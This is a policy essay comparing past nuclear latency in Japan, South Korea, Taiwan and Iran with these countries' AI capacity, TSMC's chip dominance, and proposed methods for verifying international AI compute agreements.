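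The Japan Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 Ha, a businessman, said AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" and that Japan needed its own capability in defense and cybersecurity. He was worried that other countries would use AI as leverage over Japan, but his company also had a commercial interest in the matter.

No Japanese official or strategist appears to have publicly described AI capacity as a hedge in the nuclear sense, and there is no AI counterpart to the Foreign Ministry's 1969 paper on keeping the potential to build nuclear weapons. This is unsurprising because building a frontier model would not put any treaty or alliance at risk, so Japan has no reason to stop short of one. Noetra is behind because it started late, not because the government is holding it back.

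## Taiwan: does making the world's AI chips protect it?

South Korea's frontier project and Japan's Noetra both plan to use Nvidia chips, which are made mostly in Taiwan. This gives Taiwan leverage over other countries' AI, but making chips and building leading models are separate abilities. Taiwan makes processors for most of the industry and has no model near the frontier, while China has strong models but poor access to the best chip plants. Most arguments about chips and Taiwan's security concern other countries' dependence on Taiwan, not its latent AI capability.

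### What TSMC makes, and who owns it

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Its share of this contract business reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes many ordinary chips. The usual estimate for the most advanced chips is about 90 percent, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has used a figure of 95 percent for Taiwan. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, reports that Nvidia holds about 60 percent of TSMC's capacity for the main type of this packaging, so other chip designers compete for the rest.

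Taiwan's government cannot simply use these chips. Nvidia, Apple and other foreign customers own the designs and placed the orders. Foreign investors own most of TSMC, and the government owns only about 6 percent. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power, but that power is over its customers, and Taipei cannot easily use it for its own purposes.

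The plants also depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes their most advanced chip-printing machines. American companies supply other machines and much of the software for designing chips, so US export rules apply to many chips made in Taiwan. In 2020 Washington used those rules to make TSMC stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. In 2025 Washington withdrew TSMC's fast-track permission to send American equipment to its plant in Nanjing, according to I-Connect007's *TSMC and South Korean Rivals Lose U.S. Fast-Track Export Privileges for China* (2025).

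### Taiwan's own models and computers

Taiwan's best-known models are adaptations of American ones. In 2024 the government released TAIDE, a version of Meta's Llama trained further on Taiwanese material. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn also started from Llama and trained FoxBrain, announced in March 2025, in about four weeks on 120 Nvidia chips. By comparison, each team in South Korea's national contest has about 1,000 newer chips. As of August 2026, no Taiwanese model on Artificial Analysis's index had matched South Korea's Motif.

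In May 2025, Nvidia and Foxconn said they would build a larger computer with the government, using 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has about a quarter of the training speed of the newer Rubin. Under the assumptions used earlier for Rubin, this machine could do about 10²⁶ FLOP of training in ninety days, more than Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-5. If Foxconn finishes it as planned, Taiwan will have enough chips for a serious attempt at training a large model. It would still need people who have trained one from scratch, and it has many fewer of them than engineers who know how to make chips.

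Electricity is scarce too. Foxconn's chairman said the site would need 100 megawatts but would start with 20 because power is limited in Taiwan. The island imports more than 95 percent of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so a big data center would compete with the chip plants for power.

Taiwan has a reason, mostly not shared by Japan and South Korea, to want its own AI model. Fifteen undersea cables connect it to the internet, and China could cut them before an invasion or during a blockade. Taiwan then couldn't reach foreign AI services, even if Washington wanted it to have them. A modest model running on the island would still work while the power lasted, but that might not be long, since Taiwan stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas.

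### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison wrote in 2000 that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan from China. The idea, as McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, summarizes it, was that chips were to Taiwan what oil was to Kuwait, something so important that the United States would intervene to protect it. People have since added that China needs the chips too. The full argument has four steps:

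1. China and the United States both depend on chips from Taiwan.
2. A war would stop production, whoever won.
3. China would therefore lose more from an invasion than it could gain.
4. The United States would fight to keep its supply, which makes an invasion still less attractive to China.

The second step is the strongest. Chip plants need steady power, imported chemicals and constant help from foreign suppliers, and a war would interrupt all of these even if no missile hit a factory.

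American policy has weakened the first step. US rules already bar TSMC from making leading chips for China's biggest technology companies, so those companies have less to lose. McKinney points out that each new peacetime export control reduces the shock a war would add. China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan and would suffer badly without them. But the best AI processors, where Taiwan's lead is greatest, give it the least protection.

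The third step is the most disputed, since China claimed Taiwan long before the island made any chips. McKinney replies that this explains why China wants Taiwan, but not why it has not invaded for 75 years. Its leaders have presumably judged that an invasion would do China too much harm, and losing the chips is now part of that harm. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that a Chinese government willing to invade would already have put politics above economics, and that only stronger military defenses would deter it. Both could be right in different circumstances, because the loss of chips might well discourage a government tempted by a good opportunity but would matter much less to one that believed it was about to lose Taiwan permanently.

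The plants could also attract an attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called for China to seize TSMC to secure its own industry. One economist's speech is weak evidence of government policy. Captured plants would also soon run short of foreign parts, but McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would eventually get them working well enough. If so, American export controls have made the plants more valuable to China, because it cannot buy the chips they make.

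The fourth step rests on the comparison with Kuwait. Kuwait's oil helped to bring in an American-led coalition in 1991, but only after Iraq had invaded, and the oil was part of the reason for the invasion. Chips may have strengthened the American commitment to Taiwan, but that commitment is older than Taiwan's chip industry. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in the 1990s, when TSMC was not yet the world's leading chipmaker. Some Americans regard dependence on Taiwan's chips as a danger to the United States, as Goldstein (2026) does in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

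There is no good test of the whole argument, because China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC was founded but did not invade before then either. Chinese military pressure short of war has grown while TSMC has been most dominant, with large exercises around the island since August 2022. The shield evidently does not prevent such pressure, but there is no reason to expect it to, since exercises leave the factories running.

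### The broken nest

In *Broken Nest*, the American scholars McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed turning the likely loss of the chip plants into a deliberate threat. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought, so they wanted a punishment that would still hurt China after a quick victory. They cited a Chinese analyst with navy connections who said the Chinese military aimed to succeed within 14 hours, before American and Japanese forces could respond.

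Taiwan would announce that it would destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and lead a ban on chip exports to China. It might also signal that an attack would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons, a version of Fuhrmann's deterrence by proliferation in which the allies do the arming. In return, the United States would assure China that it did not support formal independence for Taiwan.

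Taiwan could carry out a threat to destroy its chip plants within hours, whereas a country relying on latent nuclear deterrence would need months to build a weapon. But the threat lacks credibility, because once an invasion was succeeding, Taiwan's leaders would be destroying the livelihood of people who had to go on living there. McKinney and Harris suggested making the destruction automatic for this reason, but few elected governments would want to tell voters that they had set up the country's largest company to be destroyed.

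Their historical precedent is also weak. Sweden threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War, and Germany did not invade. But Sweden was selling Germany the ore throughout, so Germany could get it without fighting, whereas China cannot buy TSMC's best chips.

The proposal was unpopular almost everywhere. The Chinese government published a long rebuttal. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would already have done enormous damage, and that Flournoy's objection implies Americans would keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. Taiwan's security chief said in 2022 that destroying the plants was unnecessary because they could not run without foreign parts. The defense minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the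 United States destroy them.

A milder version emerged in 2024, when Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. This is more believable than explosives because a foreign company could do it and the damage might be reversible. But a reversible shutdown also deters less, and the signal might not get through if China had cut the cables. McKinney himself thinks it would improve deterrence only marginally.

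### What Washington asked for

While scholars debated how the plants might deter China, the US government set about reducing its own dependence on them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 | TSMC pledges $12 billion for its first plant in Arizona |
| March 2025 | TSMC adds $100 billion to pledges that had already reached $65 billion |
| September 2025 | Lutnick asks for half of the chips Americans need to be made in the United States |
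| January 2026 | Taiwan and the United States agree on investment and tariffs |
| July 2026 | TSMC adds another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion |
| December 4, 2026 | President Trump attends the groundbreaking for the fifth phase in Arizona |

A law signed by President Biden provided a subsidy of up to $6.6 billion for the first investment. The Trump administration relied on tariffs instead. In January 2026 Lutnick said that Taiwanese chip companies that did not invest in the United States might face tariffs of up to 100 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026).

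Lutnick had also linked the chips to Taiwan's defense, saying in September 2025 that Washington could not guarantee it would defend the island unless Taiwan moved a large share of production to America, Lawrence Chung reported in the South China Morning Post. He argued that the United States needed "reasonable self-sufficiency" to protect Taiwan, as quoted in *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production to US*, and suggested offering some kind of security guarantee in exchange. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taiwan would not agree to a 50-50 split and had never promised one, KEYT reported.

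Lutnick has a point, because a country that ran out of chips early in a war would struggle to keep fighting. But being able to make its own chips would also give it less reason to enter the war.

The January agreement did not include the split. According to the Commerce Department's summary, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. The summary contains no promise to defend Taiwan.

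The agreement also covers future American tariffs on chips. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant in the United States, it could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free. Once the plant is finished, the limit would be 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant that could process 100,000 wafers a year (the silicon discs on which chips are made), the allowance would fall from 250,000 wafers to 150,000. To keep the larger allowance, a company would have to start building another plant.

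Taiwan got less certainty than it had hoped for. In June, Cheng was still asking Washington to settle the quotas before starting any chip tariffs, and said of the tariffs "the later the better", according to the Central News Agency (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported that in July the United States imposed a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese goods, which it might change after a separate inquiry. In late November, after Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, Taiwan's government said it was confident that its 15 percent rate would hold.

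The two sides also describe the bargain differently. In September 2026, Lutnick said Taiwan would bring 40 percent of its chip production to America, Chen and Chi reported for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus. Taiwanese trade officials did not respond to the broadcaster's questions. At the December ceremony, Lutnick instead said that 40 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans use would be made in the United States, up from less than 2 percent, according to China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). The second target is much easier to meet, because Taiwan also makes chips for the rest of the world. At the same event, Trump announced a total investment of $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026), but the White House stood by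 Trump's number.

Washington made Taiwan close its nuclear reactor in 1988, but it never asked Taiwan to stop making advanced chips, because American companies need them. Instead, it wanted part of the industry in the United States, where neither China nor Taiwan's own government could cut it off. Taiwan had little choice but to negotiate, since it depends on the United States for weapons and as a market. Even so, it refused the demand it disliked most and got a limit on tariffs in return for investments that TSMC partly wanted to make anyway. This was a better result than it got in 1988, most likely because the United States depends on its factories.

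### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan has tried to keep its most advanced chipmaking at home. According to the Taipei Times (2025), its legislature amended the Act for Industrial Innovation in April 2025 to require companies to get approval for certain overseas investments, including those that might harm national security. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed an "N-1" rule, under which plants abroad may use only technology at least one generation behind the best in Taiwan, according to TechSpot. Officials later considered requiring a two-generation gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. When TSMC announced its latest investment in July 2026, the government repeated that the largest capacity and the newest technology would stay in Taiwan.

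A gap of one generation would do little to keep AI chips in Taiwan. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process, and TSMC was already selling wafers made with its newer 2-nanometer process in the third quarter of 2026, so the N-1 rule would let Arizona make the best current AI processors. A two-generation rule would keep more production in Taiwan, but it would conflict with TSMC's plans. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that the Arizona site will make 2-nanometer chips and eventually use A14, the generation after that.

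The slow pace of construction in the United States protects Taiwan better than the rule does. By September 2026 the economics ministry had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's American investment since 2020, about a sixth of the planned total, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). The January agreement set no deadline for the $250 billion. The campus is supposed to have 12 chip and packaging plants, and large plants take years to build. American dependence on Taiwan will probably last well into the 2030s, but it will shrink over that time, and China can see that.

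### If Taipei kept chips for itself

If Taiwan's government wanted 10,000 Rubin chips for a national AI program, in normal times it would buy them from Nvidia, as South Korea plans to. It would have a reason to seize them only if Washington refused permission or a crisis left no time to order.

The quantity would be tiny by TSMC's standards. Each Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon, and a wafer holds about sixty of these. Even if half of them were faulty, 10,000 chips would need fewer than 700 wafers, and TSMC can process well over a million wafers a month. At $30,000 each, 700 wafers would cost about $21 million. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in iNews24 that TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $15 billion a month. Taiwanese companies publish their sales every month, but nobody would notice a difference of about 0.1%.

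Nvidia would notice, though, because it would be missing chips it had already promised to someone else, worth about $550 million at the price Morgan Stanley estimated for Noetra's chips. TSMC could instead make extra chips from Nvidia's design, so that none went missing. That would take several months and require about 80,000 stacks of memory, which only three large companies make, none of them Taiwanese.

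| Who would notice | How soon | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Within days or weeks if its own chips were missing | Alert Washington, withhold software and support, and move later orders elsewhere |
| Memory makers | When someone ordered memory that matched no known customer | Refuse to deliver |
| The US government | Soon after Nvidia complained | Raise tariffs, delay weapons, restrict AI models, or stop machine parts and servicing |
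| China | When the dispute became public, or earlier through spies | Use it to divide Taiwan from the United States |

These times are rough guesses, but Taiwan could hardly keep the program secret for long, because the chips' owner would be counting them. In the 1980s, by contrast, the CIA needed an informant to learn what Taiwan's nuclear scientists were doing.

Governments can still be slow to act on what they know. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed, a company linked to the scandal over Nvidia chips that reached China, until November 2026. That was months after Secretary of State Rubio had briefed Commerce Secretary Lutnick about one of its executives, according to China Money Network. But a seller that has been paid has little reason to complain about where its chips went, whereas Nvidia would report a theft at once.

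If Washington responded by cutting off machine parts and servicing, TSMC's plants would slow down and American AI companies would lose their main source of chips. It would more likely delay weapons deliveries or raise tariffs on other goods, which would hurt Taiwan without hurting Nvidia. The world's dependence on TSMC therefore gives Taiwan some protection against the harshest American penalties, but not all penalties, and that protection will weaken as TSMC's Arizona plants expand.

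If Taiwan's government took Nvidia's chips even once, it would also damage the business that gives Taiwan this protection. Companies trust TSMC with their designs because it does not compete with them or favor one over another. After a seizure, every customer would have a stronger reason to pay for factories outside Taiwan.

Taiwan's leaders seem to understand this. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was an "indispensable" partner in American AI, not a competitor. The State Department replied that the United States benefits from engagement with Taiwan, and welcomed TSMC's additional $100 billion investment in America, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

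## Could a latent AI power reassure others as Japan did?

Nuclear safeguards in Japan have four steps: declaration, counting, inspection and a judgment about the country as a whole. Researchers have been designing an equivalent for AI, mostly for agreements between great powers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on the IAEA's framework. Organizations would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for, and verifiers would check that the declarations were true and complete. "Large" means thousands of chips running for several months. South Korea's planned 10,000 chips would qualify, but the 1,000 or so that each team in its national contest uses probably would not.

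Within about a year, governments could start checking where chips are. Finding out what the chips have computed is much harder, and no treaty defines which AI systems a country may not build.

### Counting chips

A register of advanced chips would be the closest equivalent of Japan's plutonium accounts. It would list each chip by an identity number and track it from the factory to the data center to the scrapyard. Because TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, a register could cover new ones from the start. Chips already sold would be harder to cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced, a hundred times as many as South Korea plans to buy.

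Somebody then has to check that the chips are at their registered locations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that could help the United States enforce its export controls. Visiting a data center is effective but expensive, and the owner can stage what the inspector sees. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and set up dummies with serial-number stickers in their place. A cheaper test is to pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy.

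Chips can also help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the response. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of South Korea's frontier project. Nvidia is developing such a system, and in March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. The method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing. A skilled owner could also distort the timing by rerouting the signals.

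### Finding out what the chips did

The European Union already requires more of developers whose training runs exceed a set size. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules rely on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari rated 20 tools for monitoring or controlling AI hardware, including these:

| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 | What it could miss |
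|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers in person | Usable now | Whatever happens between visits |
| Measuring electricity use | Usable now for large sites | Whether the chips are training a model or simulating the weather |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Chips that users own themselves |
| Chip registers and location checks by software | Needs engineering but no basic research | What the chips compute |
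| Secure counters built into chips | Needs research | Work on older chips |
| Cryptographic records of a training run | Needs research | Runs on undeclared chips |

The tools a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. South Korea and Japan plan to install their Rubin chips well before then. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing insecure chips with four million new ones, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

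Inspectors could instead put their equipment around the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. It converts the traffic into short codes called hashes, which do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The inspector keeps the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then send the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation to see whether it gives the declared result. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

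1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site has handled. If one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Sampling can therefore expose large-scale misuse but would rarely catch a few forbidden requests to a finished model.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A version that could withstand a government determined to cheat would surely cost more. The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed. It would not stop the run itself, and it cannot help with undeclared buildings.

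Employees may notice a secret project that monitoring equipment misses. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as one of the few verification methods that are ready to use. Employees would see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, and would regularly meet verifiers in person so that the employer could not easily silence them. They could report anonymously and perhaps earn a reward. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large secret project would have many potential informants. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, loyal team, especially as AI takes over more of the research. But even a small team can contain an informant, as Taiwan's nuclear scientists discovered in 1988.

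### Judging a whole country

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons program. It has since tried to assess each country as a whole. Assessing a whole country is the weakest step in reassuring others about AI.

Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A 1-megawatt site has cooling much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Even a data center with 100,000 H100s might escape detection if it were hidden, although hiding it would be difficult.

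Better chips make the problem worse because they make it possible to train a serious model at a site that satellites can barely detect. By Nvidia's figures, a 10-megawatt site, near that limit, could power about 4,000 Rubin chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, those chips could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in ninety days, more than twice the estimate for GPT-5.

Better algorithms have the same effect without anyone buying a chip. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips this year would take roughly 170 to 3,300 next year. The country's capability would grow, but even a perfectly accurate register of its chips would show no change.

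The theft of a model also leaves nothing missing from an inventory, because the thief takes a copy. A country could not convince others that it had given a model up, because it might have kept a copy too. When Japan returned research plutonium in 2016, the Americans could weigh it on arrival. Barnett describes verified deletion of a model as an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips.

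A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 280 times larger, so this may not yet be a practical way to train frontier models.

Renting chips abroad is easier, and a national register would not show it. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but a customer can split a job among several companies so each part stays below the reporting limit. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Washington could probably learn a good deal about what Japanese and South Korean developers rent. Beijing would learn much less, although it is more likely to need reassurance.

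A visible event would not necessarily settle the question either. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point expresses doubt that anything comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligent AI.

### What the country would be proving

Even if all these methods worked and inspectors certified that South Korea had used its 10,000 chips exactly as declared, they would have confirmed that it had trained a frontier model, which is what a worried neighbor feared. Safeguards can reassure people about Japan because making electricity is different from making bombs and Japan has promised in a treaty not to make bombs, whereas no treaty forbids a country to build a frontier model.

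Most proposals fill this gap with a limit on training compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use such a limit as a stand-in. They suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, but think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss that in detail. There is also no agreed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that would ban training above a particular amount, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit would have banned Kimi K2.5, and the highest would have allowed Grok 4.

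It is also unclear why South Korea or Japan would accept a ban, since both are openly trying to build better models. A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would have to guarantee them access to the best foreign models, and the June 2026 cut-off gave both good reason to doubt such a guarantee. Taiwan might not be able to join, because China opposes its membership in international bodies.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". They argue that inspectors could visit nuclear power stations without learning much about a country's other military forces. AI is used throughout both the civilian economy and the military, so inspectors who saw enough to verify a limit might also see valuable secrets. Devices that reveal only hashes are an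 attempt to solve this problem, but they are still only designs.

### Narrower promises

A country could promise to keep its military AI visibly separate from its civilian AI, which is a more modest commitment than not building a model. Vaynman and Volpe want leading governments and companies to do this, for example by running military AI on different hardware. They cite long-range missiles as a precedent. In the 1960s missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites, but by the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground. The armed forces had their own reason to make that change, since silos helped missiles survive an attack, but they have no obvious reason to make military software look different from civilian software.

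A promise about military use would also be easy to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. A country could train a civilian model under full inspection and then adapt it for war on a few unmonitored chips. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the use of weapons data in training, but concede that small models may be good enough for many narrow military tasks.

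Security standards for model weights look more practical. A government could promise that its developers would encrypt their best models, restrict access to them and let outside experts test the defenses. Employees would know whether their colleagues followed the rules, so whistleblower programs would be a good way to check this promise. The promise would also address Washington's reported worry about a South Korean company's links to China. But good security would not reassure Beijing, which would worry about what Seoul or Tokyo did with the models.

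Advance notice of large training runs would be the least burdensome form of reassurance. If a government gave a month's notice of a ninety-day run, its neighbors would have about four months before the main training finished. That is more warning than they could count on if Japan decided to use its separated plutonium for weapons. Inspectors and electricity records could help confirm that an announced run was taking place, but only a search of the whole country could rule out an unannounced one. Notice would therefore prevent misunderstandings between governments that wanted to avoid them, but it would not expose a government that hid a run.

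### The risks of disclosure

Any of these arrangements would give outsiders information that they could misuse. In the system that Baker and colleagues propose, a company's declarations of how it uses its chips would include its model weights and training code, which a thief could use immediately. Declarations of where the chips are would be less valuable to a competitor but could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar danger. But both of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to hope that the United States would retaliate on their behalf.

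The locations themselves may not matter much. Epoch AI used public sources and satellite images to identify sites that hold 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, and companies often announce new data centers. An attacker would learn more from a building's layout, its power supply and the names of the people who work there. Barnett suggests that an agreement to restrain AI might require governments to track leading researchers and interview them regularly. That would create a list of the people whose loss would most harm a program. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, so this is a plausible concern, especially for Taiwan.

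In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND observes that openness about technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. He considers deliberate vulnerability as one way to reassure a rival, but notes that a country cannot fully pursue it while fully protecting itself. Confidential inspection would ease this tension between reassurance and protection if the inspectors kept what they learned secret, but it would also leave the public and governments outside the arrangement with less information to judge by.

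Publishing the figures is also politically risky, since a hostile government could use a count of AI chips against the country, as China did with Japan's plutonium accounts. The country could not reply that it was within an agreed limit, because no such limit exists.

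## What the cases share, and whether latent AI would deter or provoke

The nuclear and AI cases differ most in how openly each government worked and in who tried to stop it.

| Case | Dependence on a protector | Secrecy | Outside inspection | Stated intent | Who applied pressure, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, nuclear | High: American defense and reactor fuel | Low | Yes | Electricity | The United States in 1977, over the Tokai plant; China since late 2025, through accusations and export bans | Japan may still reprocess and owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium |
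| South Korea, nuclear, 1970s | High: American troops and loans | High | Yes | Electricity | The United States, Canada and France, through loans, reactor sales and warnings | It gave up the French plant and suspended Project 890 |
| Taiwan, nuclear, to 1988 | High: American weapons and imported reactor fuel | High | Yes | Research and electricity | The United States, through demands, checks and an informant | It closed its research reactor |
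| Iran, nuclear, to 2026 | None | High at first, then partial | Yes, but shrinking from 2021 | Civilian energy | Israel and the United States, through sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | It lost its main enrichment plants, and inspectors lost track of its uranium |
| South Korea, AI | High: American defense and Nvidia chips | Low | None | A model to compete with the world's best | Nobody, so far | Parliament funded the frontier project |
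| Japan, AI | High: American defense and Nvidia chips | Low | None | Models for industry and robots | Nobody, so far | Noetra has started work |
| Taiwan, AI chips | High: American weapons, chip designs and machines | Low | None | To supply everyone | The United States, through tariffs and demands to move production | TSMC pledged $265 billion for Arizona |

Where a country depended on a protector, the protector applied most of the pressure and did not need force. Iran had no protector to lose, and its enemies eventually bombed it. Japan only partly fits this pattern, because it depended on the United States about as much as South Korea did, yet Washington compromised with it within months. Dependence made American pressure effective but does not explain why Washington wanted to apply it.

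Secret weapons work comes closer to explaining which countries lost plants or reactors. South Korea, Taiwan and Iran all did such work, and all three had losses. Japan's secret studies were only papers, and no comparable program followed. Secrecy did not protect the programs for long, since American officials learned of South Korea's within months and had an informant inside Taiwan's.

Inspection and public statements explain much less. All four countries had international inspectors, and all four governments said that their nuclear programs were peaceful.

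In AI, by contrast, South Korea and Japan announce what they want to build and publish what they will spend. No inspectors check their work, and no government has tried to stop them. In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreigners' access to two models, but it did so to prevent misuse, not to keep South Korea from building its own models. The United States has pressed Taiwan hard over where TSMC builds factories, but not over any Taiwanese model.

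These cases can't support much more than that. Scholars study Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Iran because they came unusually close to a bomb or because something dramatic happened there. Belgium could also have built a bomb in the early 1980s, and hardly anyone worried about it, so a list that included more such countries would make latency look less dangerous. The cases also aren't independent. India's test in 1974 made Washington stricter with several countries at once, so its treatment of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan partly reflects a single policy. The only AI cases are these same three countries, and those cases have barely begun.

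A few cases can disprove a simple rule, such as the idea that inspection keeps a program safe from attack, but they are too few to show how likely any outcome is. Japan and Iran, the most tempting pair to compare, differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference led to their different outcomes.

### What a threat to build a model would cost a rival

Fuhrmann's deterrence by proliferation works only if other governments fear another country getting nuclear weapons, as they usually do. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports that President Kennedy expected a Chinese bomb to be, in an adviser's words, "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Senator Lindsey Graham thought Iran's most likely retaliation was to race for a bomb.

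A South Korean or Japanese threat to build a frontier model would frighten a rival much less than a threat to build nuclear weapons. China already has strong models. North Korea might fear South Korean cyberattacks, but it already has to worry about American ones, and the United States could provide its allies with better models than they could build. Building a model breaks no treaty and risks no sanctions, which makes the threat easy to believe, but the lack of penalties also reflects how little other countries mind.

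The threat must also come with a promise of restraint, which neither Seoul nor Tokyo can offer because both are already trying to build good models. In 1974 the Shah of Iran warned that his country might arm if others did, hoping that they would hold back. A similar warning about AI today would come too late to prevent a race, because China and the United States started one years ago.

A government could threaten to do more harm by publishing a frontier model's weights. Publication would hurt the leading companies and spread dangerous abilities, including to countries that cannot build such models themselves. But the government would need to have the model first, so this is not a latent threat. If South Korea published the weights, it would also be giving the model to North Korea.

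### Whether a model could arrive in time for a war

Deterrence by delayed attack works only if a country can build the weapon before it loses the war. Judged only on speed, AI does well, because a team could adapt a downloaded model into something useful within weeks. That would have been too slow for Iran's twelve-day war of 2025, but fast enough for a war that lasts years, like the one between Russia and Ukraine.

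A country with a finished model would still have to turn it into a weapon. The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that carrying out a brilliant idea for a drone swarm takes factories, production methods, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since a model can find and exploit software flaws as soon as it is running.

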